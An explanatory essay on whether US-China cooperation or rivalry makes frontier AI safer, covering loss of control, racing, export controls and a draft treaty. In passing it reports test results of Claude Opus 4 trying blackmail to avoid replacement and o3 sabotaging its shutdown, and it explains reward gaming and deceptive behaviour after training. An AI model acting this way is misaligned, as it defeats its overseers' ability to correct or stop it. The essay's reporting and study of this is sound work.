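# International AI cooperation or great-power rivalry: which is safer, and what each side assumes

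## What the dispute is about

The United States and China build the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. Some governments, companies and researchers think the world would be safer if the two countries jointly limited this work. Others think it would be safer if one of them, usually the United States, stayed ahead, because its rival might cheat on an agreement or abuse its power if it won.

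Many people hold parts of both views. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown of AI development on safety grounds. He wanted to slow China through export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips to a rival, but also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that, in response, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", while President Donald Trump maintained that stronger regulation could let China overtake America.

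The gap remained in November, when Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of "SI", as Business Standard reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Researchers use the term more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

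### What "safer" can mean

The dispute over safety involves at least four harms, and people often fail to address each other's arguments because they are weighing different harms.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, count a situation as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how training could produce such a system. Training rewards a model for behavior that stands in for what people want, and a capable model may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good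 behavior in training does not reveal the goal behind it, so the model may act differently once it is in use. Almost any goal is also easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off.

It is still unclear how likely loss of control is. On the evidence so far, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for most components of such a scenario. The paper assesses the evidence without estimating the odds, and it recommends more research on the danger.

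Misuse by criminals or terrorists is a different problem, because the AI does what it is asked and the danger comes from the user. Bengio and colleagues report that malicious actors and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Some people see misuse as most of the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers reason about AI risk, counts eight who regard AI as a tool without a will of its own and therefore think any danger to civilization starts with the humans using it. Someone who believes this has little reason to slow American laboratories out of fear of AI itself, but good reason to worry about who else gets the technology.

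Great powers could go to war even if no AI malfunctions and no criminal misuses one. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two governments may each overrate their chances of winning. AI could also speed up warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Finally, a state may prefer to strike first if it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this fear would lead to war, since both countries have nuclear weapons and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that Washington accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again.

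Most arguments for an American lead come from a fear of lasting domination, either by one state over the others or by an authoritarian government over everyone in its reach. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

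Besides these four, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two slower processes: a series of AI-driven disruptions that wears societies down until they collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems even though each system follows its user's intentions.

A policy that lowers one of these dangers can raise another. For example, a long American lead in AI could make an authoritarian China less likely to dominate the world but make nuclear war more likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and an American company develops a system that can do almost all remote work. Beijing fears that the system will rapidly improve AI to far above human level, and threatens war unless American development slows. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly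 could empower a dictator at home.

Reducing the risk of losing control of AI can also raise the risk of domination. A joint pause might lower the first risk, but it would raise the second if one side kept working in secret. Even a purely technical success can have both effects, since an AI that reliably obeys is less likely to escape control and more useful to a tyrant.

The dispute also concerns whose safety counts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. The moral claim requires an extra premise, that the nation's victory would be much better for the world, and a person can accept the argument from self-interest without accepting that premise.

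### Unavoidable is not the same as preferable

Arguments for competition often combine two claims: that rivalry over AI is unavoidable, and that rivalry with a lead is better than the alternatives. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, places AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", meaning the kind of contest between a rising and a ruling power that Thucydides blamed for war. Allison adds that the United States "can compete—and win". The two claims need different support, because the first depends on what the two governments want and what they can check, while the second depends on the value of a lead and the downsides of racing.

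Some people hold one claim without the other. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predict a US-China race in their detailed scenario but do not endorse it. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) takes the race as given but still argues that the US has a security interest in working with China to make it safer. Trump's remark in Shenzhen that the United States "won't allow" robust regulation fits the opposite pattern, because it expresses what he wants and leaves open whether regulation is possible.

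Confusing the claims does practical harm, because predicting a race can help cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as AI policy that mainly aims to reach AGI first. A racing state avoids anything that slows its own labs and tries to slow its competitors' labs. They accept that racing may be justified if an opponent is certain to race, but they deny that this is certain, because each country's conduct affects the other's. If Washington speeds up because it thinks a race is inevitable, Beijing may feel compelled to follow, even if it had not been racing.

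### A ladder of cooperation

"Cooperation" is as loose a word as "safer". It covers arrangements that ask almost nothing of the two governments and arrangements that would reorganize the whole industry. From the least demanding to the most:

1. Incident hotline: senior officials keep a secure line open, so that neither side mistakes an accident for an attack.
2. Exchange of testing methods: each side explains how it checks models for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading a human operator.
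3. Matching domestic rules: each government puts similar safety duties on its own companies, for its own reasons and without a treaty.
4. Declared training runs: each government gives notice before a training run, the large computation that produces a model, above an agreed size.
5. Verified limits: both governments cap training runs or stocks of chips, and each checks the other.
6. Moratorium: both halt a defined kind of AI development for a time.
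7. Joint development: the states pool the most advanced work in a single international project.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for modest cooperation. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a bonus. Sheehan wants each country to make its own AI safer out of self-interest, and the two to trade knowledge where that helps. Trading knowledge is difficult because research into how to test for an ability can become research into how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. In return, China can offer several years' experience in registering and testing models under mandatory rules.

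*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out stages of cooperation that begin with secure channels, move to advance notice of large training runs and then verified limits, and end with a formal treaty. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments start by telling each other where their major data centers are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. Neither would have to stop anything, and each could better judge whether the other was close to something dangerous.

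The most concrete proposal for a moratorium is Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarizes it, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Joint development has an older model in the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, American proposals from 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Rendall and colleagues warn that joint development of AI faces some of the same obstacles.

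Many people reject a moratorium but want a hotline. Export controls are compatible with several levels of cooperation, as Amodei's position shows. Sheehan would keep export controls out of the talks, because a government that adopts safety measures only to get chips is unlikely to carry them out well.

The big step on the ladder comes at verified limits. Before that point, most of what a government is asked to do is useful at home, whatever the other side does. From there on, each side gives up something it would rather keep unless the other gives it up too. This is arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Either side could then defect, which means breaking the agreement, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage, for example by training a forbidden model in an undeclared data center.

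Verification is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement. Under Plan A, each side would declare its compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity it uses to train and run AI. Inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centers, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters. Verification has to reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond, but it does not have to make cheating impossible.

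In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and provoke the same steps in return. For example, the United States adds data centers to avoid falling behind. China cannot tell whether they will serve office software or weapons research, so it adds its own, which American officials take as proof that they were right to build. This can happen without any agreement or cheating, and without either government wanting domination. The two camps disagree on the factual question of whether Beijing is mainly frightened or wants to dominate whatever Washington does. Restraint and openness can calm a frightened government, but the same restraint gives an opening to one bent on domination.

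### Why two countries dominate the question, and where others count

*The Closing Window* calls the United States and China the two dominant actors in both AI development and geopolitics, so a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without them. Having so few parties also gives some hope for cooperation. *Agreements Have a Clock* draws on work by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake.

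But neither country controls everything it needs. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status is already a possible cause of war between the two. Because chip-making is concentrated in a few places, governments can also track or restrict hardware there, and *The Closing Window* recommends preserving that concentration for this reason.

Cloud hosting matters because a company can rent computing power abroad that it cannot buy at home. In November 2026, according to Business Standard, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that makes data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil subject to a license requirement for advanced American chips. The rule is meant to keep China and other adversaries from using offshore computing power built on American designs. An agreement on computing power would need the help of host countries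 like these, or at least a way to see what runs in their data centers.

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) objects that describing AI as a two-player race hides the aims of other governments. Turobov's project examined 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the G20, and found agreement on goals such as accountability, data protection and security cooperation, but not on methods. Most of this agreement concerns the use of AI in public life, and it is little evidence of whether two rivals would stop a training run.

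*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars among smaller states could also push someone to deploy AI that nobody can reliably control, though it concedes that the evidence for this is weaker than for great-power escalation or terrorism. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let many actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a deal between two governments only a temporary solution.

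People disagree about what to do mostly because they answer a few questions differently. What does each state gain by breaking an agreement? Does one state's lead make the world safer, and can the leading state keep it? Could anyone tell whether the other side was complying? What happened when rivals tried to limit other dangerous technologies? How much time is there, and which side benefits from delay? What do the US and Chinese governments want?

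## The case for competing and staying ahead

Officials in the Trump administration, executives at Anthropic and a number of foreign policy analysts want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever leads in advanced AI will gain great economic and military power.
2. China wants that power, and no agreement could reliably stop it from pursuing it.
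3. If the United States holds back its own companies anyway, China will catch up or overtake it.
4. The world is in more danger if the Chinese Communist Party leads in AI, or draws level, than if democracies lead.
5. A democracy with a comfortable lead can afford to take care over safety.
6. Therefore the United States should stay ahead, slow China down where it can, and refuse treaties that would limit its own AI.

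Some people who want an American lead accept only part of the list. Anthropic, for example, supports regulation at home, while Trump sees little danger that would call for extra care.

### Why an agreement would fail

No higher authority can make states keep their promises. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that governments cheat when a treaty threatens their security or prosperity, and that AI agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They also argue that authoritarian states use such negotiations to weaken international norms, and that Russia and China have done this with the rules of the internet.

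McBride and Thierer also doubt that anyone could catch countries cheating on binding AI limits. Nuclear inspectors look for parts that are rare, expensive or hard to move. To check an AI model, inspectors would probably need deep access to the model, its training data and its code, which companies guard as trade secrets. The first government AI safety institutes ran into this problem when companies refused them early access. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see a similar problem in arms control generally, because an inspection that exposes cheating can also expose secrets that help an enemy. McBride and Thierer still think it is wise to talk to other countries about AI safety, but they object to binding limits.

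McBride and Thierer's objections count more against some agreements than others. They point out that people within a single country cannot agree on what a "safe" or "aligned" model is, which would be a serious problem for a treaty about how AI should behave. But two governments could cap the size of training runs without agreeing about values. McBride and Thierer also expected the cost of training the best models to fall quickly, which would make training harder to monitor. Spending at the frontier has instead kept rising. White House science adviser Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

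Some proponents of competing use game theory to argue that a pause would fail even if every government took the risk of human extinction seriously. They name four conditions for a lasting pause and say AI meets none of them.

- **The game has to continue.** Rivals who deal with each other again and again can cooperate, because each would lose more from future retaliation than it would gain by cheating once. But superintelligence might give its first owner a decisive advantage. A state that cheats and gets there first has ended the game by winning it, and nobody can retaliate.
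- **Each side has to be able to check the other.** Nuclear weapons programs leak physical evidence, and everyone would know about a nuclear attack within minutes. Forbidden AI research can look just like permitted research, including safety research, until it produces the dangerous system. If a rival needs longer to notice than the cheater needs to secure its advantage, the threat of retaliation is empty.
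- **Pausing has to be the rational choice.** A government cannot know the odds that its rival is cheating. Proponents assume that it will therefore minimize its greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between what it got and what it could have had by choosing differently. A government that paused while its rival secretly won would have enormous regret. If it cheated and its rival found out, it would lose only the benefits of cooperation and suffer some punishment. By this rule, it should cheat.
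- **Uncertainty has to favor caution.** Someone who is unsure whether a bridge will hold can wait for an engineer. A government that is unsure about its rival gains little by waiting if the evidence never becomes clear, and meanwhile the rival may be getting closer.

The reasoning about regret depends on the winner being able to control superintelligence. If people would lose control of it, a government that cheats and wins ruins itself along with everyone else, so it has much less reason to cheat. Proponents reply that cheating is then a gamble, and that the most reckless governments would be the ones to take it. To check for cheating, a government could monitor chip factories and data centers much more easily than research, though a better algorithm might let a cheater do without those facilities.

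Even if a pause would fail, the two countries could still develop the technology jointly, so that neither gets there alone.

### Why a democratic lead would be safer

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that made an influential early argument for an American lead. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that a lead of a year or two would give the United States some time to work on safety, while a lead of a month or two would force it to rush.

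Anthropic's *2028* (2026) develops the same idea through two scenarios. Anthropic published it on May 14, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*).

In the first scenario, Washington tightens its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is still growing. When American laboratories make a big advance that year, China doesn't achieve anything similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes in its controls open. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there.

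Anthropic fears the second scenario mainly because of the risk of authoritarian domination. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, which limits how far they can go. AI could do much of that work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and to China's sale of such tools to other autocrats. In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that if the Chinese Communist Party wins, it will shape how people develop and use AI around the world.

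Supporters of competition also fear that a rival would use AI militarily. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Its example is Mythos Preview, its own model from April 2026, which finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything comparable.

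The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, replies that powerful technologies spread through armies and economies much more slowly than this. Ding has studied more than ten such technologies and found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces. China is also slow to adopt new technology, and its rate of cloud computing use is about half that of the United States. Ding concedes that AI could spread faster if it speeds up its own development, but still expects organizations to need time to adapt. He also argues that China could keep pace in AI without authoritarian rule spreading worldwide. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

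Supporters of competing also argue that a lead would let democracies write the rules. Anthropic expects other countries to prefer the partner with the best AI, which would enlarge the coalition that sets standards and give Washington more influence over Beijing. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they would go best while the United States is far ahead. Ding answers that tighter chip controls would make such cooperation harder. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, similarly argues that Anthropic should have been urging dialogue.

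That leaves the claim that a lead buys time for safety. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, Anthropic argues, companies in both countries will hurry products out before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also regards Chinese developers as less careful:

- In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any results of safety tests, and none published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.
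- A US government center tested R1-0528, a May 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with a common trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models in the comparison.
- Anthropic gave the same DeepSeek model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. It refused 4 of them, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13, as Anthropic's co-founder, Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House committee.

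These results are good evidence that the Chinese models had weaker protection against misuse in 2025, but they are less informative about loss of control. Clark described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, an American model, learned that it was about to be replaced and sometimes tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Models from every major laboratory did similar things in tests. Clark still told the committee that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Fifteen months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", which suggests that managing it at home was harder than Clark had implied.

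Others doubt that the lead could ever be long enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

### How to keep the lead

China is strong in most of what AI development requires. According to Chhabra, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and it trains far more scientists and engineers. It is weaker in advanced chips. Chhabra calls access to those chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

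Anthropic cites an analysis of company product plans that projects Huawei's chip output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, measured in total processing performance. By another estimate, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightened its restrictions. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models can then help build their successors.

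Despite the shortage, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American frontier. Anthropic attributes this to their talent and to two ways around the controls. The first is smuggling restricted chips or renting them abroad. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Chinese companies also train models in Southeast Asian data centers. The law did not prevent this when Anthropic wrote, but the Commerce Department's November rule has since addressed it. The second is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

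Anthropic therefore makes three recommendations. The US government should stop the smuggling and the offshore access, and limit China's supply of chip-making equipment more strictly. It should punish distillation and help American companies detect it. And it should promote American AI abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three, since they would hold back its competitors or help it find customers. That does not make its figures wrong, but its domestic rivals have raised the issue. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* that the company uses a real Chinese threat to win support for rules that would protect its own position.

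### Why restraint at home would help China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect that an international agreement, or strict domestic regulation, would burden the United States but not China. American courts would enforce the rules against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent their enforcement in China. They think this is why Beijing favors international rules. China is behind in models and chips, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else down while it tries to speed up. They want Washington to deny China chips, equipment, cloud access and talent, and to develop American AI "as quickly as possible".

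Dodge and Hochberg argue that verification is close to impossible because nobody can inspect or cap computing time, models or engineers. But their own plan requires governments to track chips and chip-making tools around the world, and they admit that a lot gets past current enforcement. If officials can track the hardware well enough to keep it from China, they have at least some of what they would need to count it under an agreement.

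The Trump administration opposes restraint more broadly. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi. He argued that policy focused on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

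David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, warned that too much regulation could use up an American lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Lifland modeled a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the median case, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. If both estimates are roughly right and China did not slow down at all, a fairly modest rule would use up a substantial part of the American lead.

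The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* adds that a pause would come too late for some dangers. Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to break into Taiwanese government websites. On this view, no sensible leader would give up advanced cyberdefense tools in the hope that someone else would punish the attacker.

The usual reply is that these arguments count against the United States stopping alone, which few people propose as a permanent policy. Lifland wants the United States to pause first to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume development if China proves determined to race. Others deny that China would race whatever the United States does. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China will not slow down if America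 does "one of the biggest misunderstandings" about the two countries.

### Disagreements over chips and over the danger

People who agree that America must win disagree about whether to sell China powerful chips. In December 2025 Chhabra urged the administration not to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, and said that relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as letting China into the World Trade Organization. The administration allowed the sales anyway. On January 15, 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The government also takes a share of the proceeds. Trump asked for half, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang offered 15 percent, and they settled on 25 percent, according to Cameron (2026), *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales,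 CEO says*.

Huang argues that selling to China preserves American influence there, while restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Leamer accepts controls as one tool but warns that, without a plan to spread American technology, they may push China to build its own chip industry faster. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that executives at Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute is a main constraint.

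The cabinet is also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads a camp that wants to cut China off from advanced American technology (Croucher, *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*, 2026). In November 2026, Bessent publicly accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to stop China from obtaining Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to PBS News (*Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026).

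The disagreement about loss of control is even wider. Garekar reports that Trump calls the AI companies' warnings "a hoax" and says that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". Huang also considers the risks overblown. Clark, by contrast, told Congress that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", because the United States also had to get safety right. Dodge and Hochberg take the danger seriously too, citing tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They see this as a reason to keep advanced AI away from adversaries, but not for the United States to slow down.

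A lead gives a country the chance to be careful, but it makes the world safer only if somebody decides to use that chance. If the president believes the danger is a hoax, the government has no reason to give up any of its lead for safety, and the companies would have to do so on their own while competing with one another.

### What has to be true

The case for staying ahead is strongest if all of the following hold:

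- China would break an agreement if it could, and would keep going if the United States slowed down alone.
- Washington could not detect a serious breach early enough to respond.
- The country that builds the most powerful AI can keep it under control. Otherwise neither side gains by winning.
- The American lead is long enough to be useful, and chip controls hold China back more than they speed up its own chip industry.
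- American companies and officials would use the extra time to make AI safer.
- China would not respond to a growing American lead with sabotage or war.
- The United States would use its power better than China would, including under presidents not yet elected.

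## The case for agreed restraint

The case for agreed restraint rests mainly on the concern that if nobody can control the most powerful AI, it hardly matters which country builds it. A system that escaped its American makers would endanger Americans as much as anyone else, so the United States could win the race and still end up worse off than if there had been no race. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it.

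People can support agreed restraint even if they think disaster is unlikely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which cites the survey, points out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely.

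### Why winning may not be worth it

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from national self-interest, as supporters of racing do. They attribute four assumptions to those supporters:

- AGI is technically possible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive advantage.
- Every country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
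- Some other country is racing already, or is likely to.

Proponents of agreed restraint accept, for the sake of argument, that AGI may come soon and that a great deal depends on who gains a decisive advantage. But they doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain one, and they deny that its rival is bound to race.

A decisive advantage may require a very long lead. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A rival that falls behind can also steal the leader's models. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies in 2025 were generally at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would stop the best-resourced state hackers. If theft failed, the rival could sabotage the leader's data centers or bomb them. Supporters of racing can answer that AI will soon speed up its own development, so a short lead will quickly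 become a long one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are most likely to lose control of AI during such a burst of progress, in which case no country would have the advantage.

They argue that there was no AGI race in 2025, noting that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. Trump's talk of winning has since made an American race look more likely, but Rendall and colleagues, writing in 2026, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

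Some people favor racing because they think researchers need advanced models to learn how to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give three reasons why this doesn't justify a race. Even perfectly obedient AI could help a tyrant or provoke a war, and preventing that takes laws and agreements, which are slow to make. Safety tests are also of little use in a race, because learning that a model is dangerous helps only if somebody can then stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

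Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then score the possible outcomes for each country and change the scores as their argument proceeds. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
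| Both countries hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original scores describe a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The final scores describe a stag hunt, in which each side does best by showing restraint if it trusts the other to do the same.

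The danger of a race isn't enough to turn the first game into the second. Counting that danger lowers the score when both countries race, but each still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Doubting the decisive advantage removes the extra reward for racing alone, but racing still never scores worse than holding back, and it scores better if the rival races. Restraint becomes the best reply to restraint only once the benefits of cooperation are added, so the argument depends on a working agreement. Even with the final scores, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

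There is one possible exception. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival. If so, and if joining the race would make extinction more likely, a country might do better to hold back even while its rival races.

Katzke and Futerman made a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), calling a race to superintelligence "self-defeating". Earlier that year, a commission that advises Congress had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. Supporters of such a program believe that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the larger this advantage is, the more dangerous the race becomes, because a rival that also expects it has a reason to attack before losing, and whoever controls the winning system could use it to seize power.

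The triple risk in Rendall and colleagues' title is that the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war. AI could create a new path to war if governments let it decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as "dead hand", and a weaker state falling behind might be tempted to do the same. Governments may also fear that a rival's AI will find their missile submarines, leaving them unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these forces even against superintelligence. But a mistaken fear could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

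### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a full draft treaty in 15 articles. It would stay in force until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. This limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as much computation to train. Companies could keep running those models, but any further training would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

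Limiting the size of training runs would not be enough to stop progress, because algorithms keep improving. Each year, developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

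Owners would have 120 days to place any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so people could do little with a smaller cluster kept at home.

The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. A technical body under the Council would track chips and set detailed rules. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each mid-sized training run in writing, at the site, and both governments would keep using their own spies and satellites. If one suspected a secret project, it could ask for an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.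 The two governments would therefore depend heavily on their own intelligence services to check on each other.

Members would first enforce the treaty with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. Members could take the same steps against countries that never joined. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters.

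Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty has serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, because it would have to stop at the same limit as everyone else. The world would go without some useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspectors might expose secrets, and governments would gain powers that they could abuse. They still prefer all this to a race that might end in extinction. They do not want the United States to stop alone, because they think that would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

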